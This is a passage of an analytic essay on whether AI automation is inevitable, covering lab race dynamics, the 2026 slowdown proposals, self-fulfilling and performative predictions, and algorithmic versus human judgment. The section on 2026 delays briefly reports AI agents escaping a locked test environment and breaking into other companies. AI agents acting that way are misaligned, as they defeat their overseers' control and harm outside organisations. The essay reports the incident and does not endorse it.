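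Another reason encryption is a poor guide to AI is that anyone could copy encryption, while training the most advanced AI models takes large data centres full of specialised chips that a government can find. The comparison becomes much better once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves.

Drago's best example is renewable energy. Fossil fuels had no good substitute for a long time, so governments and investors paid to develop solar and wind power and supported them until they could compete on price. If that is right, the third step of the argument has a gap, because whether a technology has a good substitute depends partly on what people decide to develop.

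A single person's decision can also change history. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. Reporting an attack might have led to nuclear war. If small events can have such large effects, people can learn rather little about their future from the order of inventions. A determinist can reply, correctly, that Petrov did not change which technologies were possible or useful, but millions of lives may still have depended on his decision.

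### Replacing workers and assisting them

To explain why machines that replace people should win, Barnett and colleagues imagine two ways of cleaning rooms. A person with a vacuum cleaner has to be in each room to clean it, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

An invented example shows how this could affect a worker. Suppose a cleaner with good tools does three rooms an hour and a robot does two. If the robot costs $12 an hour, each room costs $6, and the cleaner can match that price and earn up to $18 an hour before paying for the tools. If the robot's cost falls to $2 an hour, the cleaner's maximum falls to $3. The cleaner is as good at the job as before and can still find work, but perhaps not at a wage anyone could live on. In an earlier article that Drago quotes, Barnett put the chance that wages would fall below subsistence at about one in three within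 20 years and two in three within 100.

Drago hopes that AI that assists people can stay competitive. Individuals who want to remain employable outnumber companies that want to automate, so makers of assistive tools could get feedback and improve faster, much as solar panels became cheaper with scale. Drago's own company, Workshop Labs, is developing AI models tied to individual users, so both sides of this argument have a commercial interest in it. Drago also admits that the plan has a weakness, since people who have already lost their wages can't buy the tools.

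Events so far have supported Barnett and colleagues. In late 2025 the AI Safety Newsletter reported that the best AI agent could fully automate only 2.5 per cent of a set of real remote-work projects. By June 2026 Anthropic was saying that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's internal code. Writing code used to be a large part of an engineer's job, though not all of it.

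Competition also forces automation only where buyers are free to choose the cheaper service. A country can require human judges in its courts even if automated ones would be cheaper. Barnett and colleagues would probably answer that such a country will fall behind. They might be right if it required humans in every job, but a country can surely afford human judges.

### Inevitable eventually, so hasten it now?

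Even if full automation is certain to come, that only rules out never automating. It doesn't follow that anyone should bring it forward. Death is certain too, and few people consider that a reason to hasten it. Barnett and colleagues also give a separate reason to hurry, which is that automation would bring abundance and medical cures for billions of people now alive. But that reason, if good, would apply even if automation were avoidable.

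Their essay also treats the timing as open. They say that "delaying or regulating" the use of a technology may be possible, and they end by inviting software engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". Drago compares this to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but still wrote a pamphlet urging people to start one. Trying to speed up something certain is not contradictory, but it means the pace is a matter of choice.

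A ten-year delay in automation could greatly reduce job losses. Suppose a country has 400,000 lorry drivers, of whom 10,000 retire each year. Partly automated lorries allow fewer drivers to carry the same freight, so nobody new joins the trade. If fully driverless lorries take over in ten years, 300,000 drivers lose their jobs. If they take over in twenty, 200,000 do. The extra decade spares 100,000 people only because retiring drivers weren't replaced. If companies had kept replacing them, all 400,000 drivers would lose their jobs whenever the change came.

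Waiting also does harm, since people will die of diseases that AI might have cured. Suppose that automation would bring the same benefit every year for the next *T* years, but has a 10 per cent chance of going irreversibly wrong and bringing none. Its expected value is 0.9*T*. If ten years of safety research would cut the risk to 5 per cent, the expected value of waiting is 0.95(*T* − 10), which is greater when *T* is more than 190. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today should therefore refuse the delay, while someone who gives equal weight to later generations should accept it. If the decade would achieve nothing, both should refuse. Much of the disagreement about haste may be about whose interests count and whether people would use the time well.

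### If we don't, others will

Many people who would like AI to develop more slowly still build it, because they expect somebody worse to build it if they don't. Lawfare quotes Anthropic's version of this argument, a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have companies focused on safety among the leaders.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best move leads to a result both dislike. In the invented payoffs below, higher numbers are better and company A's payoff comes first.

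| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains one point by racing, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1, although both could have had 3.

A promise to slow down doesn't help, because a company that trusts its rival's promise still does better by racing. Suppose instead that inspectors catch a racing company with probability *q*, and it then loses *L*. Racing yields 4 − *qL* if the rival slows down and 1 − *qL* if the rival races, while slowing down still yields 3 and 0 respectively. Once *qL* is greater than 1, slowing down is better in both cases. With a penalty of 2, inspectors must catch more than half of the companies that race, and with a penalty of 10, more than one in ten. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons included no system for checking compliance, and the Soviet Union ran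 a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

Rivals who compete year after year can also restrain each other by slowing down only as long as the other does. They need to see what the other is doing, and the arrangement fails if one victory gives the winner a permanent lead.

The game may not be a prisoner's dilemma. If a company that races alone is likely to lose control of what it builds, racing while its rival slows down might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each company would then prefer to slow down as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Some industry leaders talk as if they believe this. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes a memo in which OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably pursues the aims its makers intend, could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

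Real agreements are harder to reach than agreements in a two-player game. Axios mentions American fears of losing the lead to China, the spread of models with published weights, and a stock market with roughly 40 per cent of its value tied to AI. These are serious obstacles to a slowdown, but they don't make one impossible. A company in a race might not slow down alone, but governments make laws partly to deal with such problems.

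### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that each company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. According to Notebookcheck, they wanted a mechanism that others could verify, which means a higher *q* in the game above.

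By then there had already been some delays. Fortune (2026) reported that export controls had kept two Anthropic models offline for several weeks, and that OpenAI had postponed the full release of one of its own after officials examined its capabilities. OpenAI also paused training after its agents escaped from a locked test environment and broke into at least two other companies. But in September Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both taken steps to pause training, were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time.

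That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and the four biggest AI companies endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In November Amodei set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include risk assessments, outside audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and "speed limits" on using AI to build better AI. Amodei rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that the size of the risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build and govern AI.

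One proposal would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. If nothing else could proceed during the wait, a 75-day wait would add about a year over five generations of models. That is short compared with the decade in the earlier example, but it may be long enough to test a safeguard or pass a law.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports the challenge approvingly. They don't need permission, but the prisoner's dilemma is part of the reason they might want government involvement, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Companies can evidently tolerate small setbacks, since Anthropic says it delayed the first stage of training its next model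 by six weeks. It also already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

In November Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He argued that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying, while the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. The charge could be true even if Amodei is sincere, because a rule can solve a shared problem and also enrich the companies that asked for it. Exempting small models would answer part of the objection, but VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, especially those people can download and modify.

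Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but says that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable. He welcomes Amodei's warning about a race to the bottom, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself and notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

Amodei, Sacks and Karpf disagree about who should set the pace of AI, but all three assume that people can set it. Even the charge of regulatory capture makes sense only if rules would change who builds AI and how. This is evidence only of what they believe, and they could be mistaken. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement. Everything that happened in 2026 is consistent with Barnett and colleagues' argument, because they never denied that delay was possible. It would count against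 their argument if countries chose for many years not to build a kind of AI that any of them could have profited from.

### An older disagreement about history

People predicted runaway technological progress long before computers existed. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, who had studied how quickly coal output doubled, predicted that progress would come to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, trace today's arguments about AI back to ideas like this. They call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists" and their opponents "skeptics". In their view, the two camps disagree mainly about three questions that technical knowledge can't settle: whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can usefully predict, and whether technological progress will keep accelerating.

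The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis have argued about acceleration for years. Kurzweil sees exponential growth, while Modis sees S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten. The two curves are hard to tell apart early on. A quantity *x* that follows the standard S-curve towards a ceiling *K* grows at a rate of *r*(1 − *x*/*K*), so at 2 per cent of the ceiling it is still growing at 98 per cent of the exponential rate *r*. Choosing an S-curve doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In 2005 Modis expected internet use to level off at about 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent.

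The skeptics' case has since weakened somewhat. Fisher and Severini cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that AI that learns from people will not outperform them, but in November 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain".

Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that AI will transform society, it doesn't follow that its course is inevitable. Amodei expects AI to change almost everything and still wants to slow its development. Fisher and Severini separate "strong" transformationalists, who are certain of what is coming, from "weak" ones, who consider it likely, and they argue that the strong position needs far more justification. They also worry that companies and governments that believe human-level AI is inevitable will want to build it first. If it does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini think this will be largely because enough powerful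 competitors believed it was.

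## Predictions that make themselves true

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for an initially false belief about a situation that leads people to act in ways that make the belief true.

Merton's best-known example was a bank run. Banks lend out most of their customers' money, so even a sound bank can't repay everybody at once. Suppose a bank keeps a fifth of its deposits in cash, and a false rumour spreads that it is about to fail. If customers try to withdraw a tenth of the deposits, the bank pays them and the rumour dies away. If they try to withdraw a third, the bank runs out of cash and closes, which seems to confirm that the rumour was true from the start.

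A depositor who knows the rumour is false should still join the queue if enough other people are joining it, because their withdrawals will soon make the bank unsound. Merton had little faith in educational campaigns as a cure and more in institutions. He noted that American bank failures fell steeply after the federal government began to insure deposits.

### Nowotny's paradox

*In AI We Trust* (Nowotny, 2021) extends the idea to predictive algorithms. Nowotny describes a "paradox of prediction" in which people use algorithms to gain some control over an uncertain future, but then start to behave as the algorithms predict, which leaves them with fewer possible futures.

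Suppose school software gives a fifteen-year-old a 30 per cent chance of passing advanced physics. Nobody tells her to drop the subject, but she does, so she never passes it. The software's records will show one more pupil with a low score and no physics qualification.

In *On our power to fulfil the prophecies of predictive algorithms*, Nowotny suggests why people give in to predictions so easily. Traditional statistics describe averages and groups, while a predictive algorithm gives one person a prediction, much as an oracle did. Its calculations look objective and hardly anybody can inspect them, so people forget that the result is only a probability. In her book, she adds that people crave certainty so much that even a bad forecast can be a relief.

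Nowotny fears "returning to a deterministic world". For most of history, she says, people thought that gods or destiny had settled the future, and they came to believe that they could shape it only in the last few centuries. She denies that technology ever changes society on its own. In her account, the future becomes fixed because people act as if it were, so they could reopen it if enough of them together stopped believing the predictions. This differs from the technological determinism that Heilbroner or Barnett and colleagues defend, because their arguments rest on things like the difficulty of making iron cylinders and the cost of labour, which don't depend on what anyone believes about the future.

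The paradox is less general than it sounds. Nowotny points out that experts had long predicted a pandemic, yet governments were unprepared for COVID-19, so people evidently ignore some predictions. People also don't always conform to the predictions they believe. A smoker who believes an alarming forecast about lung disease may quit, which makes the forecast less likely to come true and leaves the smoker with more possible futures. Nowotny ends by calling for wisdom about how AI limits people's agency. She also asks when people believe predictions and when they discard them, and the answer probably varies a great deal with the kind of prediction.

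### A score that causes defaults

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) introduces a mathematical theory of predictions that change what they predict, using bank loans as an example. A bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The applicant has to pay that rate even if they think the credit score behind it is nonsense.

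Suppose 10 per cent of a group of borrowers would default at a lender's ordinary interest rate. The lender gives them a score *s*, its estimate of their probability of default, and charges more interest for higher scores. Some borrowers can't manage the extra payments, so the true risk of default becomes 0.10 + 0.5*s*.

The lender fitted its first model to old loans made at the ordinary rate, so the first score is a 10 per cent risk of default, but 15 per cent of the borrowers default. The lender assumes that the market has got worse, retrains the model on the new data, and then repeats the process.

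| Round | Score | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 15% |
| 2 | 15% | 17.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 18.75% |
| 4 | 18.75% | 19.4% |
| Eventually | 20% | 20% |

Once the score reaches 20 per cent, retraining no longer changes it. The lender expects 200 of every 1,000 borrowers to default, and 200 do. Half of them default because of the extra interest the lender charged based on the score.

Perdomo and colleagues would call the final model performatively stable, which means that no available model fits the data better once the lender is using this one. A performatively optimal model is one that makes the smallest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. Let *θ* stand for a model's settings, *D*(*θ*) for the data that result from using that model, and *ℓ* for its error on one case. Then:

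- *θ*′ is stable if *θ* = *θ*′ gives the lowest average *ℓ* on data from *D*(*θ*′).
- *θ*′ is optimal if *θ* = *θ*′ gives the lowest average *ℓ* on data from *D*(*θ*).

A test of stability compares models on fixed data, while a test of optimality lets the data change with the model. If the lender measures its error as the square of the gap between the score and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 for repayment), the average error for a score of *s* is 0.10 + 0.3*s*. The stable score of 20 per cent has an error of 0.16, while a score of zero has an error of 0.10. A lender that predicted no defaults would be wrong about one borrower in ten, but it would add no interest, so the default rate would stay at 10 per cent, which is easier to predict than 20 per cent.

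In this case the optimal score is also best for the borrowers, but only by luck. If 30 per cent of them would default at the ordinary rate, the average error becomes 0.30 − 0.1*s*, and the optimal score is 100 per cent. The extra interest then raises the default rate from 30 to 80 per cent, and the lender, having predicted that everyone would default, is wrong about only 20 per cent of borrowers. A model's errors shrink when outcomes become more certain, whether they are good or bad. A lender that cares about its borrowers has to consider the defaults themselves, as well as the prediction errors, when it chooses a score.

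Retraining doesn't always settle down. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges on a single stable model when

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Here *ε* is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far its distribution can shift per unit of change in the model. The number *γ* is the minimum curvature of the error, so a large *γ* means that the error rises steeply as the model moves away from its best setting. The number *β* limits how fast the slope of the error can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*.

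For the lender's squared error, *γ* and *β* are both 2, so *ε* must be below 1. Each extra percentage point of score adds half a point of risk, so *ε* is 0.5. Each round of retraining therefore halves the distance from the stable score, from 10 points to 5 to 2.5. If each point of score added 1.2 points of risk instead, five rounds would take the score from 10 per cent to 99 per cent.

### Three lenders with the same records

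A score is calibrated if, among people given a 20 per cent risk, 20 per cent default. The lender above can be compared with two others. One does nothing with the score, and the other offers easier repayments to borrowers with high scores, which lowers their true risk to 0.30 − 0.5*s*.

| What the lender does with the score | Default rate without it | Final score | Default rate with it |
|---|---|---|---|
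| Adds interest | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Files it away | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Eases repayments | 30% | 20% | 20% |

Of every 1,000 borrowers, the lender that adds interest pushes 100 into default, and the lender that eases repayments keeps 100 out of it. An auditor who compares scores with outcomes would find all three lenders perfectly accurate. This kind of check can't detect the harm, because the defaults that a lender causes count as correct predictions.

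Economists worried for decades that accurate public forecasts might be impossible. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that they generally were, because publishing a forecast can change what people do, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that some forecasts can influence an outcome and still match it. Perdomo proves that learning algorithms can find such forecasts efficiently, but also shows that the forecasts may be bad. Someone who looked only at the data might think the model wasn't influencing anything and was "just a great predictor".

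A calibrated forecast can still be bad. Suppose that when a school tells all its pupils they have a 50 per cent chance of passing an exam, they get discouraged and half of them fail, but when it tells them they are certain to pass, they work hard and all pass. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so calibration gives a school that makes the first forecast no reason to switch to the second.

The lender that added interest had one warning, when its first score predicted a 10 per cent default rate and 15 per cent of borrowers defaulted. Several rounds of retraining to remove that gap left almost no evidence of the problem. A rival that charged everyone the ordinary rate might still expose it by having fewer defaults, but not if every lender buys the same score and prices loans in the same way.

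### Accurate models that harm patients

Hospitals can make the same mistake when they use forecasts to decide who gets treatment. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives a hypothetical example. A medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the treatment has side effects. It decides to treat those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre is now withholding it from the patients who would benefit most.

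Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everyone had radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group lived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 of the slow-growing group still do, but only 20 of the fast-growing group, so 20 more people die. Researchers often grade such a model by its discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Despite the extra deaths, the model's discrimination improves from 0.60 to 0.71.

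A helpful model can look worse by the same measure. If doctors give cholesterol-lowering drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one. The heart attack rates of high-risk and low-risk patients then become more similar, and the model's discrimination falls. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would lose a tool that was helping patients.

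Van Amsterdam and colleagues also show that a model that stays well calibrated after doctors start to use it is useless for making decisions, because it can't have changed anyone's outcome. The lender that filed its score away is an example. Many hospitals would probably see such steady calibration as a great success.

The proofs cover a simplified setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everybody or nobody. In that setting, someone who knows the old policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad can tell from the change in discrimination whether the model did harm. So accuracy can be useful evidence when combined with knowledge of how doctors behaved before. The simulations suggest that the harmful cases don't require extreme treatment effects, but they don't measure how many real hospitals have such a model.

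### Véliz on prophecy and power

The lender and the medical centre meant no harm, but the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz argues in her book *Prophecy* (2026) that forecasts about people are often exercises of power.

In *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, Véliz retells a story about Louis XI of France. An astrologer correctly predicted that a lady of the court would die within a week. Alarmed, the king planned to have him thrown out of a window. Before giving the signal, Louis asked the astrologer how long he expected to live. The astrologer said that he would die three days before the king. The answer sounded like knowledge of the future, and it gave Louis a reason to keep him alive, so the king never gave the signal.

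Véliz argues that facts belong to the past and present, so a prediction is at best an educated guess. A forecast about people changes what they expect and therefore what they do, whereas a weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. *Beware the AI Prophets*, The Maybe's interview with her, sums up her view of prediction as "a command disguised as a description". She takes increasingly accurate forecasts about people as a sign that somebody is controlling those people, because jailing people makes it easy to predict where they will be tomorrow. The example of the lender whose most accurate policy was to bankrupt 80 per cent of its borrowers gives this claim some mathematical support.

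In *Prophecy*, a podcast conversation about the book, Véliz and Green (2026) discuss a job applicant whom an algorithm rates as unemployable. Other companies use similar algorithms trained on similar data, so they reject the applicant too, and the first company can boast that its algorithm was right. Véliz would allow predictions about populations, for public health or supply chains, but not predictions about individuals that decide who gets a job, a grant or a prison sentence. She points out that ancient Rome made it illegal to predict a person's death, because the person was often murdered afterwards.

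The distinction between populations and individuals doesn't seem quite right. It would rule out the lender's use of individual scores to ease repayments, even though this left customers better off. How an institution uses a prediction may matter more than whether the prediction is about one person.

Véliz applies the same argument to forecasts about AI itself. In her view, an executive who announces that everyone will soon use AI for everything is selling AI. Companies buy it for fear of missing out, and their purchases make the forecast come true. In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, Véliz (2026) says that believing such predictions uncritically amounts to "obeying in advance". On this view, the essay by Barnett and colleagues is partly an advertisement for their company, which aims to automate every job.

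Self-fulfilling predictions explain the adoption of AI better than they explain what AI can do. A manager may well replace clerks because every rival seems about to do so. But belief cannot make a model solve a problem that is beyond it, although it does attract investment, which may bring the solution sooner. A forecast can also be correct even when the forecaster stands to gain from it. Véliz herself made a prediction when she told Green that AI much smarter than people was "very far away", and it too would influence people who believed it.

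Véliz also treats executives' warnings of catastrophe as bids for power. Some may be, but believing a warning has a different effect from believing a sales forecast. More people buy a product if they believe that everyone will use it. If they believe it may kill them, they usually take precautions, which makes the warning less likely to come true. The exception is when each country decides that the safest precaution is to build the dangerous product first.

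Reviewers have been divided about the book. Ethics Unwrapped found it well argued, though longer than necessary and mostly familiar in its criticisms of AI. In The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), Martin Cohen objects that some statements about the future are factual, such as that two plus two will still equal four tomorrow. He also notes that the book argues against prediction but freely uses statistics about incomes and book sales. These objections do little to weaken the argument about power, because a prediction can be both true and a means of controlling people, as a successful self-fulfilling prophecy is.

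Cohen's more serious complaint is that Véliz's remedy amounts to opting out of society. Véliz tells readers to treat predictions as invitations to defy them, but a company that defies the forecast about AI may lose business to rivals that believed it, just as a depositor who stays calm in a bank run loses money. Cohen is a little unfair, though, because Véliz also complains that the law sets no limits on predictions about individuals and imposes no liability for them. Such rules would be more like deposit insurance than individual defiance.

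### Finding out what a prediction did

Many predictions, such as a forecast of tomorrow's rain, have no effect on what they predict. Over decades, even the weather may be a partial exception, since Perdomo notes that climate forecasts shape policies that affect later weather.

Other predictions defeat themselves. Before their fight in 1971, Muhammad Ali predicted that Joe Frazier would be "no contest". According to Véliz, this made Frazier fight harder than ever and win. Perdomo and colleagues describe an extreme case in which retraining never settles down. This would happen if a traffic app predicted each morning whether a bridge would be jammed. When the app predicts a jam, drivers stay away and the bridge is clear. When it predicts a clear bridge, they all arrive at once and jam it. If the app predicts whatever happened the day before, it will be wrong every day.

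An institution can find out how its predictions affect outcomes by withholding them from some people at random. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems via Causal Domain* (2024) defines the effect of a decision-support system by comparing outcomes with and without it, a comparison that the theory of Perdomo and colleagues leaves out. Suppose each of the three lenders scores 1,000 borrowers and handles another 1,000, chosen at random, without a score. Each lender would see about 200 defaults among the scored borrowers. The unscored borrowers would have about 100 defaults at the lender that adds interest, 200 at the one that files the score away, and 300 at the one that eases repayments. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 30, so a single trial at each lender would reveal differences between the three that no accuracy check could detect.

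The method works less well for the job applicant, because other companies can still act on the algorithm's rating if one ignores it. The trial would underestimate the ratings' combined harm. A hospital might also hesitate to withhold a forecast that could save someone's life, although it doesn't know whether the forecast prevents or causes deaths until it has run a trial.

Nobody can run such a trial on the claim that AI is inevitable, because there is no comparison group of executives and investors who never heard it. Failed forecasts offer weaker evidence. Véliz recalls that glasses with built-in cameras have flopped before, so a rich company's confidence in a product doesn't guarantee that people will buy it. Later versions have sold better, however, and a determinist will say that the original forecast was only early.

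## If the algorithm is more accurate, why not let it decide?

Nothing about technology forced the benefits office to let a fraud score settle its claims. But if the score identifies fraud better than the officers did, the office may have stumbled into a good arrangement. Someone could defend it with this argument:

1. When a decision depends on a prediction, people should use the most accurate way of making it.
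2. The algorithm is the most accurate way.
3. So people should follow the algorithm, even when they disagree with it.

The argument is older than modern AI, and researchers have been collecting evidence for it for about a century.

### Experts against formulas

In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess worked with the Illinois Parole Board to predict which prisoners would reoffend after release. He listed 21 factors, such as a man's age, offence and work history, scored each as 0 or 1, and added up the scores. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

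Burgess then compared this method with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists (Recht, 2025, *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*). For predictions that a man was unlikely to break parole, the psychiatrists were right 85 and 80 per cent of the time, and the points system 86 per cent. For predictions that he was likely to, the psychiatrists were right 30 and 51 per cent of the time, and the points system 51 per cent. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the points system gave a prediction for everyone.

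The psychologist Paul Meehl collected studies like this in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In a clinical prediction, an expert weighs the information using their own judgment, while in a statistical one, a fixed rule combines the same information based on how often outcomes occurred in the past. Meehl found that the rules were seldom worse and often much better. Decades later, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* and found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. They had no large advantage in most studies, but they are also much cheaper to use than a psychiatrist.

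Bail is a modern test because a judge has to predict whether a defendant will miss court or commit a crime if released before trial. The economist Mullainathan cites a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and others as evidence that judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones. By jailing some of those high-risk people and releasing some of the low-risk ones, a court could reduce crime without jailing more people, or jail fewer people without increasing crime.

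Experts lose to algorithms partly because they are inconsistent, a problem that Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein (2021) call "noise". Different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, as Mullainathan notes, and one judge can treat similar cases differently from day to day. Doctors disagree too. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), two doctors who rated the same clinical history came within one point of each other 77.8 per cent of the time, while the AI model GPT-4.1 came within one point of a doctor 87.0 per cent of the time.

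Noise does as much damage as bias, because

average squared error = bias² + noise²,

where bias is the average error and noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose that half of a certain group of claims are fraudulent. The officers' estimates of the risk average 50 per cent, which is correct, but with a standard deviation of 20 points, so their average squared error is 400. A formula that always gives 60 per cent has a bias of 10 and no noise, so its error is 100. The formula is wrong every time and still does better. Noise is also unfair in itself, since it makes a claimant's fate depend on which officer opens the file.

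### Why averages favour the formula

Recht argues that the formula is more accurate almost by definition. Suppose 100 claims look identical on file and 30 of them are fraudulent. Anyone who sees only the file does best by treating all of them as honest, which is right 70 times. An officer who knows that about three in ten are fraudulent and flags 30 by instinct will be right about 58 times on average (49 honest claims and 9 fraudulent ones).

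The general version works the same way. Let *q* be the fraction of cases with certain data that turn out positive, and let *S*(*p*, *y*) be the penalty for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*. The best prediction for all those cases is the *p* that minimises

*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0).

Past frequencies give an estimate of *q*, and the calculation does not use an expert's intuition about a particular person. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because once people agree to grade predictions by their average score, the grading method determines which predictor is best. Similarly, physics left Edison few options for his lamp, but only after he had chosen the goal.

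The result depends on three conditions that Meehl set out. The question must have a short list of possible answers, the expert and the formula must have the same data, and the future must resemble the past. The last condition often fails. Recht points out that medical risk scores can stay in use for decades although they become ineffective within years. Meehl also thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended questions.

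### When overriding pays

Perhaps people could follow the algorithm most of the time and override it when it is wrong. Suppose an algorithm for yes-or-no decisions is right in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a person overrides it in 100. Each override either corrects an error or introduces one.

| Algorithm wrong in | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of the 100 | 20 | 80 | 74% |
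| 30 of the 100 | 30 | 70 | 76% |
| 50 of the 100 | 50 | 50 | 80% |
| 70 of the 100 | 70 | 30 | 84% |

If the algorithm's accuracy is *a*, the person overrides a share *v* of its answers, and it was wrong in a fraction *w* of those, the final accuracy is

*a* + *v*(2*w* − 1).

Overriding therefore improves the decisions only when *w* is more than one half. Someone who overrode at random would catch an error 20 per cent of the time, so the person in the second row is clearly better than chance at spotting the algorithm's mistakes, but still makes the decisions worse.

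The more accurate an algorithm is, the harder it is for a person to improve on its decisions. If it is right in 990 of 1,000 cases, a person who overrides 100 decisions, including all ten errors, still lowers accuracy from 99 to 91 per cent, because the other 90 decisions were correct.

The rule of one half assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. If the office uses the earlier cut-off of 0.8, because it thinks investigating an honest family does four times as much harm as catching a fraud does good, an officer who adds investigations has to be right more than 80% of the time, while one who cancels them has to be right more than 20% of the time.

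### The broken leg

In Meehl's best-known example, Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90 per cent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the 90 per cent figure and predict that he will stay at home.

The benefits officer who rang the woman with three addresses found a fact of this kind, which the software could not take into account. But people also think they have found such facts when they have not. Suppose that 20 of the 100 overrides in the earlier example rest on such a fact, and the algorithm is wrong in all 20 cases. The other 80 rest on hunches, and the algorithm is wrong in 12 of them. Accuracy falls from 80 per cent to 76.4 per cent. If the officer had overridden the algorithm only in the first 20 cases, accuracy would have risen to 82 per cent.

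Meehl's answer was to count how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different. If they still do worse than the table, "we would be well advised to ignore" them.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared the results of each bail judge in a large American city with what the algorithm would have achieved while releasing the same proportion of defendants. Nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. But the city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released many more people than others, which let the economists estimate the missing outcomes.

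On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have by tossing a coin.

The more skilled judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The skilled judges seem to have made better use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug use and money, while the less skilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher after a different defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. So the argument for always following the algorithm fails for one judge in ten,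 but it mostly holds for the typical judge.

### People and AI together

Most institutions that use AI leave the final decision to a person and hope that the two together will do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, examined whether this happens in 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences with Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23).

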